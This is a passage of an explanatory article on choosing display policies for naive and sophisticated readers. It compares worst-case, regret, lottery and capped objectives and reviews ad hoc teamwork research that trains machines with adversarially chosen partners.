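Guo and Spiess suggest another type of human, based on research on stereotypes. This person imagines the single most likely case that fits the screen and acts as if it were true, instead of averaging over all the cases that fit. If 30% of applicants hold a licence and the screen doesn't show whether an applicant has one, the naive human estimates the probability at 0.3 and this person estimates it at 0.

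In the earlier example of a long list of independent features, each feature is present with probability p = 0.3, and the screen has room for a fraction α = 0.2 of them. The person who imagines the most likely case assumes that every hidden feature is absent, and has a loss of 1 for each hidden feature that is present. A fixed list hides 80% of the features, and 30% of those are present, so the risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The surprise rule shows only features that are present, which leaves 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 of the list present but hidden, so the risk is 0.10.

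| Display rule | Sophisticated | Naive | Most likely value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.24 |
| Surprise rule | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.10 |

Naive people can be better or worse off than people who imagine the most likely case. The surprise rule puts so many of the present features on the screen that only one in eight hidden features is present. People who imagine the most likely case happen to allow for this selection because they estimate 0, which is closer to the true frequency of 0.125 than the naive estimate of 0.3 is.

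The surprise rule is optimal for naive people here, and they have the highest risk of the three types under it, so the weaker condition holds and the rule is minimax for all three types. With less room on the screen, such as α = 0.1, naive people would not be the worst off. Their risk under the surprise rule would be 0.161, compared with 0.20 for people who imagine the most likely case.

The rule is still minimax, but for a different reason. It omits as few of the features that are present as possible, so no policy could lower the risk below 0.20 for people who imagine the most likely case. The weaker condition therefore extends to any number of types. A policy is minimax whenever it is optimal for the type that does worst under it.

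### A wrong prior or a wrong idea of the rule

Sophisticated buyers did worse than naive ones on the real housing data, where both had a prior that fitted the homes imperfectly. A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose 30% of applicants hold a licence, but the software recognises only half of the licences in the files. It displays the licences it finds and otherwise leaves the screen blank. Of every 100 applicants, 15 have a licence displayed and 85 have a blank screen, but 15 of those 85 hold a licence that the software missed. The correct probability that an applicant with a blank screen holds a licence is therefore 15/85, or about 0.176.

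Now suppose that naive and sophisticated managers both believe that only 10% of applicants hold a licence. A naive manager who sees a blank screen estimates 0.10. A sophisticated manager, who knows that the software misses half of all licences, lowers this to about 0.053. Lowering the estimate would be right for someone who starts from 30%, but it takes this manager further from the truth. The naive risk is 0.128 and the sophisticated risk is 0.137.

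A mistake about the software can also make a manager do worse than a naive one. Suppose both managers know that 30% of applicants hold a licence, but one wrongly thinks the software never misses a licence. This manager takes a blank screen to mean there is no licence and has a risk of 0.15. The naive manager still estimates 0.30 when the screen is blank and has a risk of 0.137. A manager who knew how often the software missed licences would have a risk of 0.124.

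| Manager | Estimate after a blank screen | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prior, knows the software misses half | 0.176 | 0.124 |
| Correct prior, naive | 0.30 | 0.137 |
| Correct prior, thinks the software misses none | 0 | 0.15 |
| Prior of 10%, naive | 0.10 | 0.128 |
| Prior of 10%, knows the software misses half | 0.053 | 0.137 |

The manager who trusts the software completely does worse than the naive one only if the software finds fewer than about 59% of licences. A company can reduce this risk by telling managers how often the software misses licences, as well as what it is supposed to show. The table also shows that the naive manager whose prior is too low does better than the naive manager with the correct prior, because the low prior partly offsets the neglected selection.

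### People who read too much into the selection

Some people may recognise the selection but overcorrect for it, drawing stronger conclusions from a display than it justifies. In the earlier formula for partly naive people, where χ is the weight on the naive estimate, these people have a negative χ. At χ = −1, their estimate overshoots the correct one by as much as the naive estimate falls short, so their risk equals the naive risk. People can therefore make up to twice the necessary correction before they do worse than naive people. If χ is between −1 and 1 for everybody, naive people remain the worst case.

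The formula doesn't cover people who see selection where there is none. Under a fixed list, the naive and sophisticated estimates are the same, so the formula gives everyone the same risk. But a suspicious manager might assume the list has a hidden meaning.

In Case B, the naive-optimal policy always shows X₂, while the adaptive policy shows X₁ if both features are low or both are high. Suppose some managers always assume the software follows the adaptive policy. If it shows X₂ every time, they conclude from each screen that one feature is high and the other is low. Their estimate of X₁ is off by 10 half the time, so their risk is 50, twice that of naive managers.

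A compromise policy would show X₂ when both features are high and otherwise follow the adaptive policy. Suspicious managers would then be wrong only when both features are high, which happens a quarter of the time.

| Policy | Naive | Sophisticated | Suspicious | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows X₂ | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Compromise | 26.31 | 12.5 | 25 | 26.31 |
| Adaptive policy | 27.63 | 0 | 0 | 27.63 |

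Under the worst-case objective, the compromise is now the best of the three policies and always showing X₂ is the worst. But in Case A, the designer should still always show X₂ even if some managers suspect a code. The risk under that policy is 0.5 for managers who suspect a code and 0.25 for naive managers, but any other policy that doesn't randomise raises the risk for naive managers to at least 5.25.

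The designer may also avoid the problem by explaining the display. If the designer states on the screen that it always shows the same feature, and suspicious managers believe this, those managers have the same risk as everyone else, and always showing X₂ is minimax again. A fixed list is easier to explain than an adaptive rule, which people may misunderstand or forget.

In the experiments on selected evidence described earlier, receivers corrected too little on average, which suggests that suspicious people are less common than naive ones. This does not help a designer who uses the strict worst-case objective, because that objective ignores how rare each type is. The designer has to decide which types to include, and adding one unlikely type can change the policy, as it does in Case B.

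### Private information

Managers often know things that are not in the file, perhaps from an interview or a conversation with a former colleague. Guo and Spiess prove that such information never raises a sophisticated person's risk. Let H describe what the person can observe privately, and let ∅ mean nothing. Under squared loss, their Proposition 5 states that

R^S(σ; H) ≤ R^S(σ; ∅) for every policy σ

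The argument resembles the proof of the sophistication ordering. A sophisticated person could ignore the private information and make the same estimate as before. They use it to minimise their expected loss under the true probabilities, so it cannot increase that loss.

A designer who doesn't know what sophisticated people have observed can therefore plan for someone who has observed nothing. That person has the highest risk under every policy, so the policy that minimizes their risk is minimax over all kinds of private information. The designer doesn't need to list those kinds or guess how likely each one is.

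Guo and Spiess point out that the proof fails for naive people, because their estimate is generally not the best one given everything they have observed. For example, suppose a feature is present in 10% of cases, and the screen shows it only when it is present. A naive person who sees a blank screen estimates 0.1 when the truth is 0. This happens in 90% of cases, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009.

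Now suppose the person also gets a private hint about whether the feature is present, which is right 80% of the time. On its own, the hint is useful. Without any screen, it would reduce the person's risk from 0.09 to about 0.075. But a naive person also relies on it when the screen is blank:

- If the hint says that the feature is present, the estimate rises to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31.
- If the hint says that it is absent, the estimate falls to 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03.

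The feature is always absent when the screen is blank, so the hint is wrong in 20% of these cases. The naive risk is

0.9 × (0.2 × 0.31² + 0.8 × 0.03²) ≈ 0.0176

which is almost twice the risk without the hint. The occasional large error costs more than the frequent small improvements save. A sophisticated person knows that a blank screen means the feature is absent, ignores the hint and has a risk of 0.

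A more accurate hint can be more harmful, because the naive person trusts it more when it is wrong. The risk reaches about 0.023 when the hint is right about 90% of the time. The hint has to be right almost 99% of the time before the naive person does better with it than without it.

In this example the designer could avoid the problem by always showing the feature, but some designs don't allow that. Suppose there are two independent features, each present in 10% of cases, and the screen has room for one. The naive-optimal policy shows the first feature if it is present and the second if only that one is present. If both are missing, it shows that the first is missing. The naive risk is 0.018. A private hint about the second feature that is right 80% of the time raises this risk to about 0.024.

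Naive people are still the worst off in these examples, because the sophistication ordering holds for any two people with the same private information. But a designer can no longer find naive people's highest risk by assuming they have no other information. To protect them, the designer would have to consider what they might have heard and how they would combine it with the screen.

### When one person's choice affects another's

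So far, each person's loss has depended only on the policy, the case and their own type, but in many settings it also depends on what other people do. Pathak and Sönmez (2008) study such a setting in *Leveling the Playing Field*, an economics paper about how cities assign children to public schools.

Under the "Boston mechanism", families rank schools, and each school first admits children who ranked it first, then gives any remaining seats to children who ranked it second. If a family ranks a popular school first and doesn't get in, its second choice may already be full. Sophisticated families allow for this and may put a less popular school first, while sincere families list schools in order of preference. Pathak and Sönmez show that, in equilibrium, sincere families in effect lose priority to sophisticated ones at every school they don't rank first, so sophisticated families can gain at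 their expense.

For example, suppose three schools each have room for a third of the children, and every family has the same order of preference among them. The loss is 0 at the best school, 0.2 at the middle one and 1 at the worst, and a lottery decides who gets in when a school has too many applicants. Sincere families list the best school first, while sophisticated families list the middle school first and all get into it if they make up no more than a third of the population.

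| Share of sophisticated families | Sincere risk | Sophisticated risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1/4 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Each sophisticated family takes a place at the middle school that a sincere family might otherwise have had. The number of places doesn't change, so the average risk stays at 0.40.

Deferred acceptance, another common mechanism, gives families no reason to misstate their preferences, because ranking a school second doesn't reduce a family's chance of getting in. In this example it gives every family a risk of 0.40. A designer who minimises the average risk would be indifferent between the two mechanisms, while one who minimises the worst case would choose deferred acceptance.

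Sincere families are still the worst-off type under the Boston mechanism, but their risk now depends on λ. A worst-case designer, who can normally ignore λ, therefore has to consider which values are possible. Minimising the weighted average also becomes harder, because the designer has to recalculate both risks for each value of λ. The earlier proofs about how the best policy changes as λ rises do not apply, because they rely on each policy's risks being fixed.

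The same could happen with highlighting if several employers used the same software and competed for the same applicants. Sophisticated employers would make offers to good applicants whose strengths the display revealed only indirectly. The more of these employers there were, the fewer such applicants would be left for naive employers. A trial at a single company would then underestimate the risk for naive employers if the company's competitors later learned to read the display.

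## Regret and other compromises between the average and the worst case

When naive people are always the worst off, a worst-case designer gives sophisticated people's losses no weight except to break ties. In Case B, this designer always shows X₂, which raises sophisticated people's losses by 25 and lowers naive people's losses by only 2.625. The designer would make the same choice even if 999 of every 1,000 managers were sophisticated.

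Statisticians raised this kind of objection soon after Wald published his theory and have since proposed several objectives that give some weight to everyone.

### How a worst-case rule can ignore evidence

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) traces the objection to maximin back at least to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. The paper studies a policymaker who must use noisy data to choose between a new policy and the status quo. The maximin rule makes the lowest expected benefit as high as possible, which is the same idea as minimising the highest risk. The paper proves that, under a mild condition, the policymaker can follow this rule by keeping the status quo regardless of the data.

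For example, suppose a training programme either raises welfare by 10 or lowers it by 1, and a trial gives the right answer 99% of the time. A policymaker who follows the trial gains 9.9 on average if the programme works and loses 0.01 on average if it does harm. Never adopting the programme gives 0 in both cases, which is a better worst case than −0.01, so the maximin policymaker ignores the trial.

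The proof resembles the argument for designing for naive people. No rule can beat keeping the status quo in states where the new policy is no better. If the lowest benefit of the status quo occurs in one of those states, no rule can have a higher minimum benefit, so the states where the new policy would help don't affect the decision.

A designer who highlights for the worst case uses data about cases but doesn't need data about people. A survey showing that 99% of managers read the display correctly would not change the policy in Case A or Case B.

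One reply is that λ is hard to estimate, as the experiments described earlier suggest. The worst-case objective does not require an estimate of λ, and it protects the people who do worst. Using it may also sacrifice little, since the price of simplicity in Case A is only 0.25. The objection is serious only when that price is high, as in Case B.

### Minimising the largest regret

Savage's name is attached to the best-known alternative, minimax regret. A type's regret is its risk minus the lowest risk that any policy could give it. The designer chooses σ to minimise the larger of the two regrets:

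max{R^N(σ) − R^N(σ^N), R^S(σ) − R^S(σ^S)}

Under the sophistication ordering, risk is never lower for naive people than for sophisticated people, but regret can be, because the designer measures it against the best result possible for each type.

| Policy | Naive regret | Sophisticated regret | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, always shows X₂ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Case A, coded policy | 10 | 0 | 10 |
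| Case B, always shows X₂ | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Case B, adaptive policy | 2.625 | 0 | 2.625 |

Minimax regret and minimax risk lead to the same policy in Case A but to opposite policies in Case B, where a designer who minimises the largest regret chooses the adaptive policy. Changing the display in only one state does not help in either case, since the larger regret is then 5 in Case A and 12.5 in Case B.

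The largest regret under σ^N is the price of simplicity, and the largest regret under σ^S is the price of complexity. A designer choosing between these two policies to minimise the largest regret therefore picks the one with the smaller price. A designer who minimises the weighted average at λ = 0.5 makes the same choice, because the threshold λ* is below 0.5 exactly when the price of complexity is smaller.

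Using regret also removes the sudden jump that occurs when a tie is only approximate. In the earlier example where the second feature is 0 or 10.01, the adaptive policy's largest regret is only 0.025, so the designer chooses it.

However, regret does not measure how badly off people are. When the screen always shows X₂ in Case B, both types have a risk of 25. The adaptive policy eliminates the loss for people who reason well and slightly increases it for those who don't. A designer who cares most about the people with the highest losses has a reason to reject this policy.

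The choice of objective depends partly on the setting. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) suggests planning for the lowest payoff when a result below some level is unacceptable, as in surgery, and minimising regret when the aim is to avoid doing much worse than necessary.

*Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) shows that the average, worst-case and regret criteria generally recommend different decisions when the data cannot show which of two treatments is better. In the badge problem, however, a badge was the best kind of policy under both the worst-case and regret criteria.

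### Choosing the policy by lottery

In Case B, a designer can reduce the largest regret a little further by choosing the policy at random. Suppose the software uses the adaptive policy with probability t, always shows X₂ otherwise, and tells the manager which rule it is using. The naive regret is then 2.625t and the sophisticated regret is 25(1 − t). They are equal when

t = 25/(25 + 2.625) ≈ 0.905

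Both regrets are then about 2.38. A higher t would increase the naive regret, and a lower t would increase the sophisticated regret. No other policy's point lies below the line joining the points for these two policies, so no other lottery does better. Because both types have the same regret, the average regret is also about 2.38 for any λ.

In Case A, the lottery uses the coded policy only 2.4% of the time and reduces the largest regret from 0.25 to 0.244.

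Montiel Olea and colleagues note that the economist Charles Manski found the same formula for a policymaker who knows only the range of a policy's possible effects. If the effect is between −1 and 3, the policymaker should apply the policy to 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of people. The regret is then at most 0.75, because either a quarter of people miss a gain of 3 or three-quarters suffer a loss of 1.

*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) describes how a policymaker can carry out such a split by tossing a coin for each person, treating a random fraction of the population, or tossing one coin for everybody. These methods are equivalent on average but may differ in practice. If a company makes one draw for all its managers and the result is to always show X₂, every sophisticated manager has a regret of 25. If the software instead makes a new draw for each applicant, the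 losses even out over time.

The manager has to see which rule the software drew. In Case B, X₂ = 0 means X₁ is 10 if the software is following the adaptive policy, but it gives no information about X₁ if the software always shows X₂. A sophisticated manager who doesn't know which rule applies can't tell how much to infer from X₂ = 0. Even if this manager knows t is 0.905, the risk rises from 2.38 to 4.34. A secret lottery with these probabilities is therefore worse than using the adaptive policy, which has a largest regret of 2.625.

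The open lottery improves on the adaptive policy by only 0.25, and managers may find it confusing to switch between rules. Montiel Olea and colleagues recognise a similar problem in public policy, where officials may be unwilling to decide at random who gets a programme. They show that when the data leave enough uncertainty about the programme's effect, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, all of which sometimes randomise. They therefore look for the one that randomises least often.

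These rules can also lead to different decisions. In one of their examples, a policymaker has to extrapolate from trials in other countries. With the numbers they use, if the estimated effect in the most similar country is 20, the policymaker adopts the policy for everyone under one minimax-regret rule and for about 92% of people under another.

### Regret needs a benchmark for each type

To calculate sophisticated regret, the designer must know the lowest possible sophisticated risk. This is obviously zero in Cases A and B, but finding it is NP-hard in general. A worst-case designer needs only the naive risk. Guo and Spiess do not propose regret as an objective, and their hardness result is a practical reason to be cautious about using it.

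A designer could instead calculate regret against the best policy found so far. But finding a new policy can then change the choice between two old ones, as in this example:

| Policy | R^N | R^S | Largest regret before finding Z | Largest regret after finding Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Q | 13 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 30 | 2 | – | 20 |

Before finding Z, the designer prefers P to Q. Sophisticated people would have a risk of only 2 under Z, so finding it raises their regret under both P and Q. The designer now prefers Q to P, even though neither policy has changed and Z itself is a poor choice. This can't happen under the weighted average or the worst-case objective, because the designer can compare P and Q on those objectives without knowing what other policies are possible.

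Another option is to treat the whole sophisticated risk as regret, because squared loss is never negative. This makes the benchmark stable, but it overstates the sophisticated regret whenever no policy can reduce that risk to zero, so it favours sophisticated people.

### A range of plausible shares

A designer may not know λ exactly but still be able to rule out some values. In what statisticians call a robust Bayes approach, a decision-maker considers a set of plausible priors and plans for the worst of them. In highlighting, each value of λ is a prior, and the designer minimises the highest weighted average over a plausible range of λ.

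Under the sophistication ordering, raising λ, the share of sophisticated people, never raises a policy's average risk, so the average is highest at the lowest λ in the range. The designer only has to decide on the lowest plausible λ and minimise the weighted average there. A range from 0 to 1 gives the worst-case objective, and a single value gives the ordinary weighted average.

In Case B, suppose the designer is confident that between 20% and 60% of managers are sophisticated. At λ = 0.2, the adaptive policy has an average risk of 22.1, compared with 25 from always showing X₂, so the designer chooses the adaptive policy. Ruling out shares below about 0.095 is enough to justify this choice, whereas in Case A the designer would have to rule out shares below 0.976.

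The upper end of the range has no effect, so a milder form of the original objection still applies. If the range in Case B is 0.05 to 0.6, the designer always shows X₂, because the adaptive policy has an average risk of 26.24 at λ = 0.05. Compared with the adaptive policy, always showing X₂ lowers average risk by 1.24 if λ is 0.05 but raises it by 13.95 if λ is 0.6.

The designer can take both ends of the range into account by choosing the policy whose highest average regret over the range is lowest. Under the adaptive policy, average regret is highest at λ = 0.05, where it is 0.95 × 2.625, or about 2.49. If the screen always shows X₂, average regret is highest at λ = 0.6, where it is 0.6 × 25 = 15. The designer therefore chooses the adaptive policy.

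*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) develops a combination of this kind for games in which one team must capture a flag and only the other team knows where it is. The method starts with a best guess of the probability of each location. An imaginary adversary can then change these probabilities, but any group of locations whose total probability was at most δ must stay at or below δ.

In one example, the best-guess probabilities for five locations are 35%, 35%, 15%, 3% and 12%, and δ is 12%. The adversary could raise the third location's probability to 100%, but couldn't raise the fourth's or fifth's above 12%. The searching team minimises the highest average regret that the adversary's choice of probabilities could cause. In Aggarwal and How's experiments, the resulting strategies had much better worst-case results across locations than strategies designed for the best guess.

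The method can change the decision in Case A. Suppose the designer thinks 1% of managers are naive and sets δ at 2%. The highest average regret of the coded policy is then 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, compared with 0.25 from always showing X₂, so the designer chooses the coded policy. Under ordinary minimax regret, the designer would judge the coded policy by its regret of 10 with naive managers, however rare they were.

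### A cap on naive risk

In 1952, the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed another compromise, which they called a restricted Bayes solution. The decision-maker minimises the average risk among rules whose highest risk is below a chosen limit. Under the sophistication ordering, a policy's highest risk is its naive risk, so a highlighting designer minimises λR^S + (1 − λ)R^N while keeping R^N below the limit.

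The table shows the result in Case B for a designer who thinks that λ is 0.5 and doesn't use lotteries:

| Cap on naive risk | Chosen policy | R^N | R^S | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.5 | Always shows X₂ | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 26.5 | Shows X₁ in one state only | 26.3125 | 12.5 | 19.41 |
| 28 | Adaptive policy | 27.625 | 0 | 13.81 |

With a cap of 26.5, the designer chooses the policy that changes the display in a single state. This policy is never the only best choice without a cap, but here the cap excludes the adaptive policy. If the designer can use an open lottery, the best one under the same cap uses the adaptive policy 57% of the time, which gives risks of 26.5 and 10.71.

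A cap also limits the damage from a wrong estimate of λ. The earlier designer in Case A believes 99% of managers are sophisticated when only 90% are. With a cap of 1 on naive risk, this designer always shows X₂ instead of using the coded policy, and the average risk falls from 1.025 to 0.25. If the 99% estimate had been right, the cap would have raised the average risk from 0.1025 to 0.25.

The theory does not determine where to set the cap. The designer must judge how much extra loss naive people should bear for the benefit of others, but can at least express that judgement in the same units as the losses. Checking whether a policy meets the cap is easy, but finding the best policy that meets it can still be hard, because the designer also has to reduce the sophisticated risk.

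### Machines that meet unknown partners

Researchers have tested several of these objectives in ad hoc teamwork, where a machine has to work with partners it has never met. The policy is the machine's rule for choosing moves, and the unknown type is the partner. Developers usually train the machine with a collection of partners, each equally often, which amounts to minimising a weighted average with equal weights.

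Villin and colleagues instead let an imaginary adversary choose how often each partner appears. The training starts with a random policy and equal frequencies, and repeats three steps:

1. Measure the machine's score with each partner.
2. Raise the frequency of partners with whom the machine scores badly, and lower the others.
3. Adjust the machine's policy to improve its average score at these frequencies.

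In the regret version, the second step favours partners with whom the machine falls furthest short of the best possible score, so it requires an estimate of that score for every partner. The advantage is that a hopeless partner, with whom every policy scores the same, produces no regret and drops out of the training. In the score-based version, the adversary could choose a hopeless partner every time, and the machine would learn nothing. Villin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the machine's behaviour always makes some difference to its score.

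They first used a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, which is small enough to calculate exactly. In each round, two players who both cooperate get 4 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The nine training partners included one that always cooperated, one that always defected and one that copied the other player's last move. The results with these partners were:

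| Training objective | Average score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case score | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| Uniform mix of partners | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |

Each method did best on the measure it was meant to optimise. Compared with uniform training, the maximin machine did 1 point better in its worst case, but its largest regret was almost twice as high.

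The reason is that the always-defecting partner dominated the machine's training. The most anyone can score with this partner is 3, by defecting in every round. The adversary therefore concentrated on it, and the machine stopped meeting partners who cooperated. Since this partner never cooperated, the machine's response to cooperation had no effect on its score, and the training did not favour one response over another.

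Two copies of this machine would have a regret of 9 if they played each other. They would both defect throughout and score 3, when they could have scored 12 by cooperating.

Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy could have the same worst-case score and a lower regret. To score 3 with the always-defecting partner, the machine has to defect in the first round. After that, it could respond sensibly to a partner who had just cooperated, without lowering its worst-case score. A highlighting designer makes the same improvement by choosing, among the naive-optimal policies, the one with the lowest sophisticated risk.

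### Results with unfamiliar cooks

The second test was a video game in which two cooks work together in a small kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners with different attitudes to sharing and risk, and then tested the machines with ten new ones:

| Training objective | Average score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case score | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
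| Lowest worst-case regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Uniform mix of partners | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |

Both adversarial methods did better than uniform training on all three measures. Uniform training had the lowest average of the three methods with the original partners, at 209.7 compared with 266.9 for maximin training, although it is designed to maximise this average. It must therefore have stopped well short of the best policy, so these results do not show that planning for the worst case can be done without lowering the average.

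Villin and colleagues suggest that the adversary sped up learning, like a teacher who sets more exercises on a student's weak points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they could calculate the solutions exactly, protecting against the worst partner did reduce the average score with the training partners.

They also prove that if every new partner's behavior is within a distance ε of some training partner's, the lowest score falls by less than εT²r/2, where T is the number of rounds and r is the largest reward in a round. This bound can be too loose to be useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, new partners were within 0.5 of the training partners, so the bound allowed the lowest score to fall from 3 by up to 11.25 points, but the score stayed at 3.

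### Partners built to expose weaknesses

The results also depend on who counts as a possible partner. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) adds partners during training instead of using a fixed collection. It alternates between training a new partner with whom the machine has high regret and training the machine to work with all the partners created so far.

A partner trained only to cause regret may learn sabotage. For example, it might work well with its ideal teammate but stop cooperating as soon as the machine does anything that teammate wouldn't. The machine then has high regret but can learn little from the experience. Wang and colleagues therefore reward each new partner for staying able to work well with someone from every situation that comes up in training. In a small test game, partners trained without this safeguard almost always chose sabotage in over a third of situations,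 while ROTATE's partners hardly ever did.

ROTATE had the highest average score with unfamiliar partners in five of six tasks. In the sixth, a kitchen where each cook could work alone, the best method was to train the machine with partners who try to minimise its score, which teaches it to rely on itself. This method was the worst of those tested in two tasks where the players could not succeed without each other.

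Planning for the lowest score may have worked so well for Villin and colleagues because their adversary could only choose among partners who had already learned to cook. An adversary who can create new partners can produce some with whom nobody could score well, and the worst case then gives the machine little useful guidance. A highlighting designer faces a similar problem when deciding which types of reader to include.

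ROTATE uses regret to create partners, but then trains the machine with all of them equally often. Wang and colleagues weighted the partners equally because some regret is unavoidable. Suppose two players each have to pick one of two objects and succeed only if they pick different ones. If one partner always picks the first object and another always picks the second, no policy can have zero regret with both. Training that focused on the worst partner might keep returning to such conflicts without making progress.

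More recently, *JaxAHT* (2026), which shares an author with ROTATE, compared methods on five tasks with equal amounts of training and careful tuning. No method was best on every task. ROTATE was among the three strongest overall, but so was a much simpler method that trains the machine with partners from different training runs and different stages of learning.

A machine can score better with new partners without being better at teamwork. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) cites evidence that standard tests partly measure whether a machine has seen similar situations before, and that even strong methods struggle when partners have to agree during the task on how to work together.

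The *JaxAHT* comparison also found a problem with measuring regret. The researchers estimated the best possible score with each partner by training a machine with that partner alone. Machines trained with many partners sometimes scored higher than this estimate, so regrets calculated from it were too low. Villin and colleagues suspected that poor estimates of the best possible score had also worsened their regret method's results in the cooking game.
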